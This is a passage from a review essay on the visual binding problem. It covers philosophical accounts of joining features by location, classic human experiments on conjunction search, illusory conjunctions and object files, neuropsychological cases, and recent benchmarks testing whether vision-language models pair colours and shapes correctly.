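Location cannot bind features if it is just another feature in the list. An unordered list containing "matte, red, here, glossy, green, there" is the same whichever colour is matte, so adding "left" and "right" to a feature list would not raise its limit of 25% on matched pairs. The system has to attach each colour and each texture to a particular place. Clark compares the place to the subject of a sentence, and the features to what the sentence asserts about it. On this view, a system that attaches red and square to one place has bound them, and needs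 no further state that stands for the object.

The view is relevant to current models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models bind features using spatial indices that do not depend on what the objects are.

Clark adds a condition that makes late joining a borderline case. The two places must be the same, and the system must register them as the same. He imagines mirrors that make the colour of a red square appear in one place and its outline in another. Both features really are in one place, but the viewer doesn't see a red square. A late-joining system clearly meets the condition once it has matched the locations and answered, but it is less clear whether it does so before the question. If it stores colours and shapes under a common set of location labels, one could say that it already treats the places as the same. If it records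 the two kinds of location in different ways, it has not yet identified one place with the other.

Cohen (2004), in *Objects, Places, and Perception*, accepts that vision must attach features to individual things but denies that those things are places. He cites an experiment by Blaser and colleagues in which two striped patches were superimposed in the same region. People could track each patch separately while its colour, tilt and stripe width changed smoothly. They could not have used location to match tilt with colour, because both patches were in the same place. Cohen rejects the possible reply that each patch occupied its own tiny spots within the region, on the grounds that stripe width often cannot be defined for spots so small.

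Cohen raises a further difficulty about movement, which he takes from the philosopher Susanna Siegel. When a basketball flies towards the hoop, a record of features at places lists orange and round at one place and then at another, but it does not show that a single ball moved between them. He concludes that vision usually attaches features to objects.

Research on memory has not settled whether features are joined through location. Schneegans, Harrison and Bays (2021), in *Location-independent feature binding in visual working memory for sequentially presented objects*, report binding that does not depend on location when items appear one after another. However, *Spatial Attention in Visual Working Memory Strengthens Feature-Location Binding* notes that location may explain the apparent advantage of whole objects, which is that people can sometimes remember several features of an object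 as easily as one.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "binding". Cohen elsewhere describes the dominant view as holding that binding means representing features as belonging to the same object. Quilty-Dunn, in *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, argues that some binding does not involve attributing features to an individual. But if binding means representing which features belong together, Clark has a good case that joining features by location can achieve it, at least for separate, stationary shapes. His argument does not establish that the system has an object representation, which should keep an object's attributes together when the object moves or overlaps with something else.

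Cohen's examples also suggest a harder behavioural test, in which two patterns fill the same region. A system that joins features only by location should fail matched pairs of this kind. Passing would rule out that form of late joining, although the system might still join features by another shared property, such as depth or motion.

### Perception as inference

The contrast between perceiving an object and working out an answer faces a more basic objection. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception itself depends on unconscious inference. *Unconscious Inference* (Cavanagh, 2025) explains why this idea remains attractive. A dark patch in an image might be a shadow, a hole, hair or clothing, and the visual system has to settle on one interpretation. When a blue rectangle covers the middle of a horse, people see one animal continuing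 behind it because the lines of its back and belly match up on either side. If people represent the horse as a single object only through inference, it seems unfair to say that a late-joining model "merely infers" that the square is red.

The usual reply is that inferences within vision differ from deliberate reasoning about what people see. Cavanagh estimates that inferences within vision take between a tenth and a third of a second, and people are not aware of making them. They also persist when people know that the result is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. If the two visible ends of the horse are far apart, people see an absurdly long horse, although they know that no horse is that long. By contrast, MM seems to have worked out which spheres bulged by reasoning explicitly that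 light comes from above, and he said that he was guessing what things were.

The reply shows that "inference" covers very different processes, but it does not by itself show that joining attributes after the question is deliberate. Whether a process is automatic is separate from whether it happens before or after the question. A language model could automatically match the location of "square" with the location of "red" in a few layers, without writing out any reasoning, and still do so only because someone had asked. A person might deliberately work out that the square was red before any question was asked, then remember it as a red square when a question came.

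The objection therefore refutes any claim that object representations involve no inference. But a system that has already joined the features when it is asked a question still differs from one that has not. Researchers can investigate that difference in a network without deciding whether the network is aware of anything, which Cavanagh treats as a separate issue.

### What each arrangement predicts

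Researchers who can look inside a model can test predictions about more than its answers, such as what a probe can read before the question arrives. The choice of probe matters for this test. Suppose each picture shows a square and a circle side by side, one red and one blue. A late-joining system records whether red is on the left and whether the square is on the left. The square is red if both statements are true or both are false.

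A linear probe, which adds up weighted entries and compares the total with a threshold, cannot tell from those two entries whether the square is red or blue. For any choice of weights, the totals for the two red-square cases have the same sum as the totals for the two blue-square cases, so the red-square totals cannot both be above the threshold while the blue-square totals are both below it. A more powerful probe could easily tell the cases apart, but it would be joining the attributes itself. A model that joins attributes late could also score highly on the versions of Huang and colleagues' measure that separate binding information from feature information.

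Late joining should also require an extra reasoning step, because the model must look up the square's location and then the colour there, whereas a system with object representations needs only one look-up. But the extra step may happen inside the network's layers, so a model that answers well without written reasoning could still be joining late.

A system may also use both arrangements. According to *Mechanisms of feature binding in visual working memory are stable over long delays*, object-file theory holds that people have separate stores of unbound features as well as a limited number of bound object representations. A model could likewise have object representations for a few prominent objects and join the features of other objects only when needed.

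The predictions in the table come from reasoning about the two definitions, not from a published source. They apply to a system that uses only one of the arrangements.

| Test | Object representation | Late joining by location |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the pairings before the question arrives? | Yes, if the state holds them in a simple form | No; it can read where each colour and each shape is, but not which go together |
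| Does moving one object's representation carry all its attributes? | Yes; colour and shape move together | No; changing the location stored with the colour leaves the shape where it was |
| Does accuracy depend on extra reasoning steps? | No, for a simple question about one object | Yes, though the steps may be hidden in the network's layers |

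## How experiments on people detect binding

Psychologists who study binding in people have worked mainly from behaviour. They learn little from accuracy on easy displays, because people with a clear view of a red square and a blue circle name the colours correctly. So they make the task harder and study how much people slow down and which mistakes they make. Treisman writes in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* that no single result of this kind is compelling, so she looked for several that pointed to the same mechanism.

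In the feature integration theory she developed with Garry Gelade, that mechanism is focused attention. Treisman and Gelade proposed that people still experience unattended things as coloured shapes, rather than as loose colours and shapes, but that expectation or chance may determine which colour goes with which shape. If people need attention only to combine features, they should find a single feature quickly however many items surround it, but should have to check items one at a time to find a conjunction of features. People who are too busy to attend to each item should sometimes see features in the wrong combinations.

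### Searching for a conjunction

Treisman and Gelade tested the prediction about search by having six people press one of two keys to report whether a display of 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters contained a target. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one task the target was a green T, which people could recognise only by its combination of colour and shape. In the other they looked for anything blue or any S, so a single feature was enough. A follow-up experiment used combinations that were easier or harder to tell from the other letters.

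| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T among brown Ts and green Xs | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Anything blue, or any S, among the same letters | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |
| Red O among green Os and red Ns (easy to tell apart) | 20.5 ms | 39.5 ms |
| Green T among green Xs and Ts in a similar blue (hard to tell apart) | 55.1 ms | 92.4 ms |

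With 30 letters, people took about 1.3 seconds to find the green T and about half a second to find the blue letter or the S, according to straight lines fitted to the data.

The difference between the two columns also suggests one-by-one checking. Suppose a person takes *t* milliseconds to check each letter and stops on finding the target. If there are *n* letters and no target, the search takes *nt*. If there is a target, the person reaches it after (*n* + 1)/2 letters on average, so each extra letter adds *t*/2 to the search time instead of *t*. For the three conjunctions, the time added per letter with a target present was 0.43, 0.52 and 0.60 of the time added with it absent. For the single features, the ratio was 0.12.

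Difficulty alone does not produce this pattern. When the display contained only one letter, people responded to the conjunction, a green T, in 422 milliseconds, slightly faster than to an S (426) or a blue letter (446). Treisman and Gelade also had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. This search was slower on average than the search for the green T, but the times did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses.

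Search times can also rise with the number of items for reasons other than one-by-one checking. Pashler (1987) proposed that people move from one clump of items to the next but check all the items within a clump at once. Treisman later confirmed that people find some conjunctions much faster when the features are very distinct, and suggested that they could be taking a shortcut. To find a green bar moving up and down among green bars moving sideways and red bars moving up and down, a person could ignore everything that moves sideways and look for the green bar among the rest. The person would find it without working out the colour and motion of each bar.

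Practice raises a similar problem. Treisman and Gelade wondered whether people could develop a single detector for "green T", which would make the search as easy as a search for blue. Two people completed 1,664 trials in 13 blocks and showed no sign of it. But Peter Tse and colleagues have since found that the lines do flatten with practice, until the search resembles one for a single feature. They summarise the work in a symposium organised by Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik (2026), *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*. The improvement carried over to new locations, sizes and orientations, and even to conjunctions that people had not practised. A detector for one conjunction would not help with others, so people must have learned something more general, perhaps a better way of filtering the display. The slope of the line therefore does not prove whether people represent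 the conjunction as a unit or join its features item by item.

### Seeing features in the wrong combinations

Mistakes give more direct evidence about pairing. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) describes several experiments that kept people too busy to attend to each item. In one, people saw coloured letters between two black digits for about a fifth of a second. They had to report the digits first, then any letters they had seen and their colours. On about a third of trials they gave one letter's colour to another, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination. Grabowecky (1987), who worked in Treisman's laboratory, explains that the analysis included only trials on which people got the digits right, which helped to ensure that the digits had taken up their attention.

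Some of these errors could be guesses. A person who saw an N but missed its colour might guess "red", which happened to be the colour of the neighbouring X. Treisman and Schmidt therefore compared errors in which people reported another item's colour with errors in which they reported a colour that was nowhere in the display.

*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes a search task for detecting binding errors. If the target was a red N, some displays contained one. Others contained a green N and a red X, so a person could report a red N by combining features of the two letters. A third set contained a green N but nothing red, so a person could report a red N only by misperceiving a colour or guessing. Each display had three letters, and there were five possible colours. For any one letter, two of the four wrong colours were therefore elsewhere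 in the display and two were absent, so a blind guess was equally likely to name a wrong colour that was present as one that was absent.

People reported the target, a red N, in 68% of the displays that contained it. They also reported it in 35% of the displays where the N was another colour and a different letter was red, and in 22% of the displays with no red. The difference of 13 percentage points between the last two rates is evidence that people paired colours with the wrong letters, because misperceived colours and guesses should have been about equally common in both kinds of display.

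When people name the colour instead of answering yes or no, researchers can subtract the errors due to guessing. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, showed people a target letter and one other letter in two of four possible colours. Someone guessing blindly would name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and one of the two absent colours half the time, so guessing should produce half as many errors of the first kind as of the second. If a person names the other letter's colour 20 times and an absent colour 12 times, guessing accounts for about 6 of the 20, and the remaining 14 are counted as illusory conjunctions.

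This calculation assumes that people who guess know nothing about the colours. Someone who noticed pink but not where it was would guess pink more often than an absent colour, and the formula would count the excess as illusory conjunctions. This person has failed to bind the colour to a letter, but may have guessed the pairing without ever seeing a pink N.

Prinzmetal found evidence that people do see some of these combinations. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in displays of circles arranged in two lines, which were shown for an average of 80 milliseconds. Some displays had no plus sign but had a vertical stroke in one circle and a horizontal stroke in another. People reported a plus sign in 22% of these displays when the two circles were in the same line and 15% when they were in different lines, although the strokes were equally far apart. When both strokes had the same orientation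 and so could not form a plus sign, the rates were 7% and 5%. Five of the 12 said without being asked that they sometimes saw more than one plus sign or more than two strokes, though no display contained either.

The experiment also connects two senses of binding, grouping parts of an image and joining features such as colour. Grouping the circles into lines changed which features people joined, so distance alone cannot explain their errors. A model that grouped parts of an image wrongly might also pair their colours wrongly.

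### Whether attention causes the errors

Treisman and Schmidt found no illusory conjunctions when they removed the digits, and took this as evidence that divided attention had caused them. But Navon and Ehrlich point out in *Illusory conjunctions* (1995) that the two conditions also differed in how long people saw the display, how certain they were of the location, and how soon they reported the letters. People might have seen every letter correctly and then mixed up the colours in memory while naming the digits.

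Henderson and McClelland tested whether memory explained the errors by asking people to report the letter before the digits, and the errors disappeared. That could have been because people had less to remember, or because they gave the letter more attention. In another experiment, a signal after the display told people which to report first, so they could not shift their attention in advance. The errors became less frequent when people reported the letter first, but they did not disappear. Memory therefore explains only part of the effect.

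Henderson and McClelland also argue that the label "illusory conjunction" covers two phenomena. Most published errors occurred between items that were close together. People have trouble telling such items apart in peripheral vision even with plenty of time and no other task, an effect known as crowding. Errors between widely separated items are rarer and usually require brief displays and a competing task. These errors are better evidence for feature integration theory, but they did not quite fit it. The theory suggests that features mix when both letters are in the attended region. Henderson and McClelland found that errors depended mainly on whether the target lay just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. The location of the other letter made little difference.

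### Attributes that travel with an object

Illusory conjunctions show that people can perceive features correctly and still pair them wrongly, but not what representation people form when pairing succeeds. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs addressed this in *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992). In a lecture reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, Treisman described object files as temporary representations that people set up when something appears at a particular place and time. If the object moves or changes, they update its file.

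In the object-reviewing experiment, a person sees two shapes with a different letter in each. The letters vanish and the empty shapes move. A letter then appears in one of the shapes, and the person names it as quickly as possible. This letter may be the one that was in that shape before, the one that was in the other shape, or a new one.

People name an old letter faster than a new one, whichever shape it appears in. This requires only a record of which letters were present. They are faster still when the letter reappears in its original shape. This extra benefit is the average naming time for an old letter in the other shape minus the average time for a letter in its original shape. A feature list cannot produce it, because both letters are on the list. A record of letters at fixed places cannot easily produce it either if the shapes start above and below the centre and finish to its left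 and right, because each new position is then equally far from both old ones.

No one asks people which letter was in which shape, so they have no need to work out the pairing, yet it affects how fast they respond. This makes the experiment better evidence for object representations than a correct answer to "What colour is the square?" However, the letter's appearance may prompt people to look back at the object's history, which is why the researchers called the process "reviewing". People may therefore retrieve the link only then, although something must have kept the letter associated with the moving shape in the meantime. The experiment also tests only one attribute, the letter, and not whether colour, size and orientation would all stay linked to the moving shape as well.

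### Patients who lose pairings or shapes

Brain injuries provide another test because they can disrupt pairing even when displays are not brief. In Balint's syndrome, damage to both parietal lobes makes it very hard for people to locate things or see more than one object at a time. *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (Robertson, Treisman and colleagues, 1997) describes a patient, RM, who was shown two letters in different colours. He often gave one letter the colour of the other, even when he was looking directly at one of them and had up to ten seconds to respond. These errors are hard to explain by a brief glimpse or by memory fading while he reported something else.

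*A world unglued* reports that RM also had trouble saying where things were. When he saw one word in coloured text and another in white, he did poorly at naming the coloured one, which requires matching a colour to the word in the same place. His difficulties fit the idea that people join features through location, but his injuries were extensive and could have separately disrupted his attention and his ability to locate things.

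A patient with Balint's syndrome also showed that grouping can change which features a person sees. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the patient reported only one colour when looking at separate elements of different colours. When lines joined the elements into pairs, the patient reported both colours, apparently because each pair counted as one object. In Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik's symposium, Ana Chica and colleagues report that activity in visual, parietal and frontal areas was more closely coupled when people without brain injuries combined colour and shape correctly than when they combined them wrongly.

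A patient known as DH has neglect, a condition in which people with brain damage fail to notice things on one side, usually the left. Karakose-Akbiyik and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2026 that DH can give the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of objects but is unaware of the shapes themselves. This resembles a system that records features and their locations without forming a complete object representation. The published summary gives no error rates and does not report whether DH pairs colours with orientations correctly when several are present. Correct pairing would show that DH could link the two attributes without awareness of the shape.

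### Binding without attention or awareness

People may pair some features of an object even when they are unaware of the object. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review an experiment by Keizer and colleagues (2015) that showed people two striped patches, one after the other. People responded only to the orientation of the second patch. If they had linked the first patch's orientation to its location, a second patch that repeated only one of these features should bring back the old pairing and slow their response.

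Repeating just one of the two features slowed responses by 8.6 milliseconds when the first patch was visible, and by 5.8 milliseconds when a mask had reduced detection of that patch to chance. The two delays did not differ significantly. The result is fragile, because neither delay was significant on its own once the analysis included people who had done poorly on the main task. The two features were also orientation and location. In feature integration theory, location joins the other features, so linking an orientation to a place is a smaller achievement than linking a colour to a shape. A person can also attend to a place without being aware of what appeared there.

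Quilty-Dunn relies on an experiment by Mordkoff and Halterman (2008) in which people pressed a left or right key according to a coloured shape in the centre and ignored the coloured shapes beside it. Certain combinations at the sides, such as a yellow diamond, tended to appear when the left key was correct, but they were never targets. People responded faster when the combination at the side matched the correct key and slower when it didn't, even when no single colour or shape predicted the key, so they must have registered the combinations without trying to report them. The effect remained when the researchers moved the side shapes further away and put other shapes in between, which makes it less likely that people were attending to them anyway.

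Quilty-Dunn concludes that vision binds features in at least two ways. An object file works somewhat like a sentence, with separate elements for the object, its colour and its shape. That would explain why people can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation. Other visual representations work more like photographs, in which the same spot carries both colour and brightness and so pairs them without a separate element for the object. On his account, people need attention to create object files, and need object files to report a combination of features. Experiments that rely on reports would then miss the photograph-like kind of binding.

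The distinction is useful for vision models because a probe might find colour and orientation bound in a single patch token even if no state in the model represents the whole object. But Mordkoff and Halterman's result does not show that the combinations had a photograph-like format. For unattended shapes, people might have formed object files that were too weak to support a report.

### Doubts about the problem itself

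Some researchers, including Scholte and de Haan (2025), question whether the brain faces the classical binding problem at all. The problem would arise if different brain areas handled colour and shape, because something would have to reunite them. One reason for doubt comes from a 2019 study of the first visual area of the cortex by Garg and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn cites. It found that most cells that responded strongly to particular colours also responded strongly to particular orientations.

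Having both features in one place does not by itself bind them, however. JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu found that nearly every area they examined along the brain's pathway for recognising objects carried information about both colour and form, but generally not about particular conjunctions of the two. In image-recognising networks, by contrast, colour and form became increasingly combined in the later layers. The brain scans averaged over very many cells, so they could have missed conjunctions in individual cells. Still, the comparison gives reason not to assume that a network binds features the way a person does.

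Keeping features apart may even have advantages. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han trained networks to identify and locate objects. Networks with separate pathways for the two tasks were more accurate and needed less training than networks with a single pathway, and their advantage grew with the number of objects. When they tried using different attributes to match up the rest, location always worked best if the attributes varied independently.

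Another objection, endorsed by *The Control of Event-File Management*, is that the classical binding problem confuses two levels of description. The problem is to explain why experience seems unified when the brain's records are scattered, but "scattered" describes the machinery and "unified" describes the person. This objection applies to puzzles about conscious experience, but it does not remove the practical problem of pairing features correctly, which people, patients and networks can all get wrong.

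### Which methods work on a vision model

Classifying errors also works well with models. A researcher can ask a model for the colour of the square in a crowded picture, then count how often it gives another object's colour and how often it gives a colour that is nowhere in the picture. If answers that give another object's colour become disproportionately common as the number of objects grows, the model's ability to pair features is declining faster than its ability to detect them.

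The correction for guessing needs more care with models, because a model may guess "red" far more often than other colours. Treisman and Schmidt's comparison avoids this problem. The researcher asks whether each picture contains a red square, using some pictures where a different object is red and otherwise similar pictures with no red, and compares the rates of false "yes" answers. A general tendency to say that squares are red should raise both rates. The researcher should also keep the size and spacing of the objects constant, since small neighbouring objects may share a patch token and produce an effect like crowding.

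Showing a model a busy picture is not equivalent to dividing a person's attention. People in these experiments glimpse the picture for a fifth of a second, whereas the image tokens usually stay available while the model produces its answer. Attention in a transformer also differs from attention as Treisman described it, because every patch can draw on many others at once. A person and a model may therefore make the same error for different reasons.

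A single pass through a network has no clear equivalent of response time. A standard vision transformer does the same amount of computation for an image of a given size whether it contains one letter or 30. A response time that stayed flat as items were added would therefore reflect the network's design and would not show that the model had found the target without joining features. A model that writes out its reasoning may take longer with more objects, but the length of the text also depends on how its developers trained it to explain itself. In search tasks, researchers can instead measure how a model's accuracy falls as the number of items rises.

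Researchers could similarly adapt the object-reviewing experiment for a model that takes video. They could measure the probability the model assigns to the correct letter instead of response time, and check whether that probability is higher when the letter reappears in the shape that first contained it.

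## What vision-language models get right and wrong when only their answers are tested

A vision-language model can answer many questions about a picture correctly while making little use of it. POPE, a widely used benchmark, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object, such as a baseball glove, appears in a photograph. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran POPE on four open models after randomly deleting image tokens between the vision encoder and the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy. The other two showed no steady decline, and did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them present.

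Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the remaining tokens may hold much of the information from the deleted ones. Lan and colleagues therefore also altered the pictures. With no picture, seven models performed near chance. Hiding only the object had a much smaller effect. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 96% of the time when the object was present, 90% after the researchers blacked out its exact pixels, and 74% after they blacked out a rectangle around it. Blacking out the exact pixels leaves the object's outline visible, which may explain some of those answers. But when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures, apparently because the rest of the scene made the original object likely.

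POPE does not test binding, since a model could pass it with only a list of the objects present. Such a list can also be enough to answer questions about which property belongs to which object. For example, a model that knows there is a banana in the image can answer that it is yellow because bananas usually are.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, measured how often models answer from such expectations when the picture contradicts them. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and most models say he wrote 114. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 four-option questions about rare but real scenes. They asked 24 models each question without the image, then asked each model the questions it had got wrong again, this time with the image. GPT-5.5 repeated its original wrong answer 26% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%, and the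 smallest model, a version of LLaVA-OneVision, 72%. The overall figures suggest that larger models do better, although Ma and colleagues conclude that size does not help. For Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the rates were 63%, 55%, 43% and 37%. They also found that models could correctly answer over 15% of the questions in earlier benchmarks of this kind without the image.

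Other benchmarks are harder than POPE to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It wrote the hardest of the four from the image alone. Eleven models answered with the image, and the six smaller open models also answered without it. On the original benchmark questions, those six scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Their scores without the image were similarly low on the new questions. The contrast with POPE is partly due to format, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

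Scores on the hardest questions ranged from 10% for Phi-4 Multimodal to 42% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (36%). These questions cover charts, text and physical reasoning as well as objects. They establish that the models need the picture, but a model could still take only a list of features from it.

### Matching captions to pictures

The first tests of pairing used captions. Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues introduced in 2022, has 400 examples, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog". A model scores on an example only if it chooses the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. People score about 85.5%. *Test-Time Matching* (2025)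 reports a previous best of 58.75%, from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting, and 69.75% for GPT-4.1.

The same paper proposes a different scoring rule, under which a model only has to favour the correct overall pairing of captions and images. GPT-4.1 gets 91.38% by that rule, above the human figure, but the human figure comes from the stricter rule. Under the new rule, a guess succeeds half the time, because there are only two ways to pair two captions with two images.

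Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built a larger test, ARO, by keeping each image and rearranging its caption. They concluded that vision-language models often behave like bags of words. Huang and colleagues cite this result and an earlier study of CLIP by Lewis and colleagues as evidence that models get noticeably worse at matching features to objects when a scene contains several objects.

Rearranged captions also have a weakness: many are so absurd that they can be rejected without seeing the photograph. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, gives the example "the pants are wearing the man". Chodavarapu put 500 three-option questions about such relations to six models, with a plain grey image in place of the photograph. The models got 66% to 95% right, where guessing would give 33%. With one wording of the prompt, two of the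 models did significantly better with the grey image than with the photograph. Delisle and Perona (2026) explain in *CompoSET* that a later benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses more fluent wrong captions to reduce such clues.

Delisle and Perona also object to the images in Winoground and similar benchmarks. About 97% of the pixels differ between the two images of a pair, so a model might tell them apart by something unrelated to the caption. They generated 1,776 pairs in which a single edit changes about 8% of the pixels, and tested 22 CLIP-type models, which turn an image and a caption into one vector each and score how similar the vectors are. Each pair yields four image-caption scores, and a model passes if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. A model that scored at random would pass about 16.7% of the time, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of the scores put the two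 correct combinations on top. The best model passed 13.9% of the time.

Some of the edits swap the colours of two objects, turning a red tin and a blue bottle into a blue tin and a red bottle, so both pictures have the same list of features. Of the 22 models, 21 passed at most 5.8% of these swaps. The other, DreamLIP, which was trained on unusually detailed captions, passed 18.6%. When the edit gave one object a new colour instead, the 22 models passed between 17% and 52% of the time.

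Delisle and Perona infer from the below-chance scores that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing. That doesn't follow, because a model that scores one caption slightly higher than the other whatever the picture will also fail every pair. A system that always answers "red" scores zero on matched pairs for the same reason. A model that represents a picture as a list of features and has a fixed preference for one caption would be expected to score near zero.

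These scores also don't show that the image vector lacks the pairing. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) cites work showing that CLIP binds features within images and within text, but fails when it has to match images with text.

*The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Huang, Li and colleagues, describes a dataset of matched pairs of images. The abstract gives the design but no scores. The researchers intended the dataset to complement measurements of a model's activations, so that what the model holds internally could be compared with its behaviour.

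### Four tasks from 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that many odd failures of vision-language models have one cause, which is interference between objects that a model represents with the same features. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on four tasks. Those models are now old, but the tasks are still useful.

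The first task was visual search among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was the only green shape among red circles, all four models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. The human search experiments had similar results. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) later found that in a similar search, Qwen2.5-VL's attention went mostly to objects that shared one feature with the target, which fits the idea of interference.

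In the counting task, pictures contained up to 20 objects. The models did well up to about five objects and much worse from six. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues take this as further evidence of interference. But swapping features between identical objects can't produce a wrong answer, so errors with identical objects must come from failing to keep the objects apart. The task therefore tests grouping more than the pairing of features.

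Scene description tested pairing more directly. The models had to list every object in pictures containing 8 to 15 of them. The researchers counted the "feature triplets" in each picture, meaning sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Descriptions contained more errors when pictures had more triplets and when they had more objects. Binding errors would produce this pattern, but the researchers counted every change needed to correct a description, including fixes for omissions and misread colours, so the total doesn't show how many of the errors were binding errors.

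The last task was a set of 200 visual analogy problems. Each showed a pair of shapes and two other pairs, and the model had to choose which of the two had the same relations as the first, for instance same shape but different colour. The researchers presented the three pairs either in one image or in three separate images. They also asked the models, in separate questions, to name the features of the shapes.

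| Model | Named all features, one image | Named all features, separate images | Chose the right pair, one image | Chose the right pair, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 60% |

GPT-4V's results fit the theory best, because it made mistakes about the features when all the shapes were in one image and none when they were in separate images. Huang and colleagues report a similar finding for grids of shapes from an intelligence test, where cutting the grid into separate images significantly reduced errors in describing them. Gemini Ultra 1.5's results don't fit, because it named all the features correctly in a single image and still chose little better than chance. Its difficulty must have been with comparing the pairs. Separate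 images may also help for a simpler reason, if the system uses more tokens for each image and so represents the shapes in finer detail.

### Results from newer models

The collapse in visual search has largely disappeared in the best models. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) asked six model configurations whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 90% of the time when it answered at once and 98% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both right 98% of the time (49 of 50 pictures).

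That is strong evidence against a bare feature list. The pictures without a red T still contain red letters, black letters, Ts and Ls, so the list is the same whether or not the target is there, and a system with only that list would be right about half the time. The result is no evidence against late joining, because a model could pick out the red letters and then look for a T among them, as people may do. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each letter added to pictures that contained the target, which is consistent with checking the letters in some sequence. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens in total, so it must have done nearly all of the work inside its layers.

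The weaker models' errors were nearly all misses. A model that had lost track of which letters were red should sometimes report a red T that isn't there, and these models almost never did. GPT-4o's drop to chance therefore looks more like overlooking the target than mispairing colours and shapes.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, found errors of the other kind. They showed the same pictures to 1,250 people and to three small, inexpensive models from 2025, and asked whether a solid yellow square (or cube) was present among up to 256 objects. The models made few errors when all the other objects were yellow circles. When the others were a mixture of yellow circles and blue squares, the models reported a target in more than half of the most crowded pictures that had none. False reports became common only when the other objects included both of the target's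 features, its colour and its shape. This comparison is close to the one Treisman and Schmidt used with people.

Conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of error rates. But the models' preferred answer also varied between conditions. When the target was a solid yellow square among textured yellow squares, they missed about half the targets in the largest displays and almost never gave a false alarm. Some of the false reports of a yellow square may therefore reflect which answer the models favoured when unsure.

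Wick's counting test is less conclusive than the search test. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly counted the Ts among up to 32 letters 97% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 99% of the time. But there were never more than four Ts, and the 2024 models had begun to fail at six. Wick did not repeat the scene description or analogy tests.

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pair colours and positions with the right objects in photographs. Each of its 524 images contains a group of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, in different colours. The 9,580 questions include "What color is the leftmost car?" and "Is the middle car red?" If a model gives the colour or position of another object in the group, the researchers count the answer as a misbinding. If the answer matches nothing in the group, they count it separately.

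| Model | Correct | Matches another object in the group | Matches nothing in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |

A further experiment makes it less clear that these figures measure binding errors in current models. Xu and colleagues cropped the photographs to the object in question, with a narrow margin, and asked for its colour. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of answers that matched another object in the full photograph fell from 34% to 15%. For Gemini-3.5-Flash it rose from 7.2% to 9.0%, and for Qwen3-VL-Plus from 8.9% to 10.0%. A model can hardly take its answer from objects that have been cropped out, although fragments of neighbouring objects sometimes remain. It more likely misjudged the colour,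 for example by calling a silver car white, and the wrong answer happened to match one of the missing cars. If that happens in 9% of the crops, it could also explain most of the "misbindings" that Gemini-3.5-Flash produced with the full photographs. The evidence for real binding errors is much better for LLaVA-1.5, whose rate fell by more than half when the photographs were cropped.

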